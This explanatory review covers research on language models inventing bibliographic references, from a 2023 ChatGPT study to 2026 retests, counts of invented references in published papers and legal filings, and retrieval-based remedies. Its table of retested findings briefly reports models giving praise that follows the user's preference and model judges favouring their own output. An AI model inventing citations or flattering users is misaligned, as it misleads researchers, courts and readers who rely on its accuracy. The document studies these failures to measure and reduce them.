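Researchers can compare hallucination rates across models by giving new models an old test, since rates from different tests aren't comparable. References suit this well because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, two of which rarely invented a reference. Yet the number of invented references in scientific papers rose sharply in the time between the two studies.

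### Forty-two literature reviews

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write papers on 42 questions typical of first-year writing courses, such as what Stonehenge was for and how Brexit affected the British economy. Each prompt requested about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources. The researchers then searched Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat and other databases for all 636 cited works.

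They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched those of an actual work. They treated a wrong journal or year as an error in a real reference. Before calling an article invented, they looked through the journal issue that should have contained it and searched the publisher's website.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Invented, all works | 55% | 18% |
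| Invented, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Invented, books | 23% | 8% |
| Invented, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works with an error in the reference | 43% | 24% |

The figures for chapters are based on only 10 references from GPT-3.5 and 23 from GPT-4. The overall result for GPT-3.5 agrees with six earlier studies, in which ChatGPT invented 51% of 732 references.

The invented references looked convincing because they all followed the standard APA format and were at least broadly relevant to the topic. One GPT-3.5 paper, however, included a note that its bibliography entries were samples, not actual sources.

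### Why references are easy to invent

References almost all have the same form, so a model can learn the form from millions of examples and fill it with any content. The content of each reference is a rare fact, much like an obscure person's birthday, and the form doesn't reveal which title belongs with which authors and page numbers.

The errors follow this division. About 98% of the invented articles named a real journal, and a journal's name appears in thousands of references. Of GPT-3.5's references to real articles and chapters, 34% had a wrong volume, issue or page number, while only 6% of its references to real works had a wrong title. Books may have done better than chapters because people mention a book far more often than any one chapter in it.

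Word prediction alone can produce both correct and invented references, although Walters and Wilder reason that it should get every reference wrong. They suggest that ChatGPT may instead try to recognise references and copy them exactly. But suppose a title has ten tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, sampling reproduces the whole title about 90% of the time. At 70% per token, it does so less than 3% of the time, and the other attempts produce a different title in the same style.

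### Fifty findings on twenty models

Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. They ran each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect by model release date and took the line's value on 30 September 2026. They divided this value by the original effect, so 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has gone.

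A finding has expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. If the effect is the share of invented references, the result for GPT-3.5 would expire once the trend line fell to 11%.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing references, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing package names, hallucinating in niche domains, preferring longer answers when judging |
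| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Model judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven random numbers |

Most of the findings had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports that in 1,845 publications comparing language models, the models' median age at publication was 15.6 months. Many studies are therefore out of date when they appear.

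On the literature-review prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, but some other models still did. The trend line determines whether a finding has expired, so a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in individual models. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the results as showing that the best models invent few or no references.

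This is a large improvement, but the prompts are fairly easy because they cover broad topics with large literatures. They have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. Developers are also most likely to fix well-known failures. Models still hallucinate in niche domains and tell programmers to install packages that don't exist, though less than before.

Specialised medical questions are harder. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of ChatGPT-5 on clinical guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. The model invented 195 of its 2,736 references (7.1%), and fewer than half of the total were correct in every detail. An earlier study found a similar rate (7.9%) for GPT-4o mini, but used different prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions.

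### Counting invented references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which holds mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

Software first searched two large databases for each reference's title and found 95.1% of the titles. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news articles and other non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match. The researchers searched for these on Google Scholar and called those they still couldn't find "unmatched".

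An unmatched reference is not necessarily invented. The title may be a translation, or the databases may not include the journal. Such cases existed long before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the increase. In their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they give the regression:

$$U_{ict}=\alpha+\sum_{t\neq t_0}\epsilon_t\,\mathbb{1}\{T=t\}+\gamma_c+\eta_{ict}$$

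Here $U_{ict}$ is 1 if reference $i$, to a work in journal or other venue $c$, is unmatched in month $t$, and 0 otherwise. The main result is $\epsilon_t$, the change since November 2022 ($t_0$), when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The term $\gamma_c$ allows each venue its own usual rate of unmatched references, so $\epsilon_t$ doesn't rise just because authors cite more journals that are hard to find. The term $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\eta_{ict}$ is random error.

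Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% are unmatched now, with the same mix of venues. The method attributes the extra 0.4% to language models. In a month with a million references, that is 4,000 invented references. The method doesn't identify which ones are invented, but it implies that about 57% of unmatched references (0.4/0.7) are. To test figures like this, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The results broadly agreed with the estimates.

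| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, including a projection for September to December because the data end in August. Zhao and colleagues consider the estimate conservative, since their matching rules allow small differences in titles and they count only references whose titles don't exist.

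A more direct count is much lower. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, summarises a study by Topaz and colleagues of references with PubMed identifiers in about 2.5 million papers. It found 4,046 invented references, with a rate of 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues implies over 1,000 per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central, roughly 20 times as many. Much of this gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with PubMed identifiers, and an invented work has none of its own. The total is uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise. Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

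Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a model's mixture of real and invented references without checking each one.

Real researchers named in invented references had published 69% more than those named in comparable real references. This would make sense if models fill the author field with names common in their training data.

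### Invented cases in court

Invented citations also appear in legal filings. Walters and Wilder cited a May 2023 news report about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that courts had imposed sanctions in over 2,000 cases by October 2026. The figure is second-hand, and any such total omits invented citations that nobody checked.

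Lawyers caught citing invented cases do not always check their citations afterwards. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who cited cases that did not exist and then cited more of them in their corrected brief.

### How both trends can be true

Timing is part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before GPT-6.1-Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 existed. Even the early 2026 papers came from authors using older models. No study here shows whether the newest models have reduced the number of invented references in print.

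But models had already improved greatly between GPT-3.5 and 2025, while invented references became more common. Their share of all references in papers is roughly

$$\text{invented share}=u\times f\times m$$

where $u$ is the share of references that authors take from a model, $f$ is the share of those that the model invents, and $m$ is the share of invented ones that authors miss. Suppose authors take 1% of their references from a model that invents half of them, and miss a fifth of the invented ones. Then 0.1% of all references are invented. If a better model invents only 15% but authors take 10% of their references from it, the share triples to 0.3%.

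Greater use of language models is the best-supported cause of the increase in invented references. Zhao and colleagues used AI-text detection software to estimate how much of each arXiv abstract a model had written. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same relationship held for individual papers. Correlation doesn't prove causation, and detection software makes mistakes, but it is hard to think of another change after 2022 that would produce the same pattern.

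There is also good evidence that weaker models and harder requests produce more invented references. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 research questions without access to search. They scored each reference against the closest record in two databases:

$$s=0.60\,t+0.20\,a+0.15\,y+0.05\,v$$

The letters stand for how well the title, authors, year and venue match, each from 0 to 1. A reference passes if it scores at least 0.85, which confirms that the work exists. A reference with the right title and authors but the wrong journal and a year off by one (half a match) scores 0.875 and passes. The table shows the share of references that passed.

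| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Five references from a given period up to 2025 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight references for a survey of the field | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |

The software left many of the remaining references unresolved, and when people checked 35 of these, they judged 16 invented and 4 real and could not settle the other 15. Still, the two small open models did far worse than the commercial ones, and all four did worse when asked for recent work. The models had not learned enough papers to meet the requests, so although they almost always gave dates within the requested period, few of the references could be confirmed.

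However, this does not show which models authors use, or that their requests have become harder. In 2023, GPT-3.5 was free while GPT-4 cost $20 a month, so many people probably used the weaker model. Zhao and colleagues could not see which model produced a given reference.

Evidence of poor checking is more direct. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. Later safeguards miss most invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which was not designed to check references. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. These figures show that checking is weak, but not that it has become weaker since 2022.

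arXiv has since announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers with clear signs of unchecked AI output, including invented references.

### Knowledge, abstention or search

A model could invent fewer references because it knows more titles, because it leaves out those it is unsure of, or because it looks them up. The best explanation for the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is that GPT-4 knew more titles. GPT-3.5 gave an average of 2.4 real references and 2.9 invented ones per paper, while GPT-4 gave 8.1 real and 1.8 invented. GPT-4 therefore gave nearly twice as many references in total, whereas a model that had mainly learned to leave out uncertain ones would have given fewer. It also continued to invent most of its book chapters. GPT-4 probably wasn't looking works up either, because 30% of the links it gave for real works did not lead to them.

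A low rate of invented references from GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could come from better knowledge, abstention or search. To find out which, researchers could run the prompts with search turned off and count the real and invented references in each paper. Many real references and few invented ones would suggest that the models know more of the literature. Shorter lists with few invented references would suggest that the models leave out references they are unsure of, and a rise in invented references would suggest that search had been preventing them.

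Other evidence makes abstention the least likely main cause. In the experiment by Zhao, Tang and Qian, the models nearly always gave about five references when asked for five, even when almost none could be confirmed. This resembles the list of 25 planets, where the requested length also exceeded what the model could supply. The models in the experiment are older, but AA-Omniscience shows that some of the strongest current models still usually give a wrong answer rather than abstaining when they don't know a fact.

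Search has much stronger support as a remedy. In HalluHard, web search nearly eliminated false references. Tay explains how specialised tools for finding academic papers can go further by leaving the final check to ordinary software:

1. The tool searches a database and gives each paper it finds a label, such as R1.
2. The model writes an answer and puts these labels after its claims.
3. A program checks that every label belongs to a paper from the search. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.
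4. The program replaces the labels with references from the database, so the model never writes a title from memory.

Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. A checking service flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with wrong or missing details. The test was small and informal, though two earlier evaluations of similar tools also found almost no invented references.

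Asking a model to check references from memory is much less reliable. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models as citation checkers on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them published after the models' training data ended. Four models that had otherwise done well, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged real papers 35 to 62 percentage points more often. A program that looked references up in databases performed about equally well on old and new papers.

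Looking up a reference only works if the database is reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that apparently don't exist and are listed only because other papers cite them. A search tool that uses these entries could retrieve an invented work, which would then pass the label check.
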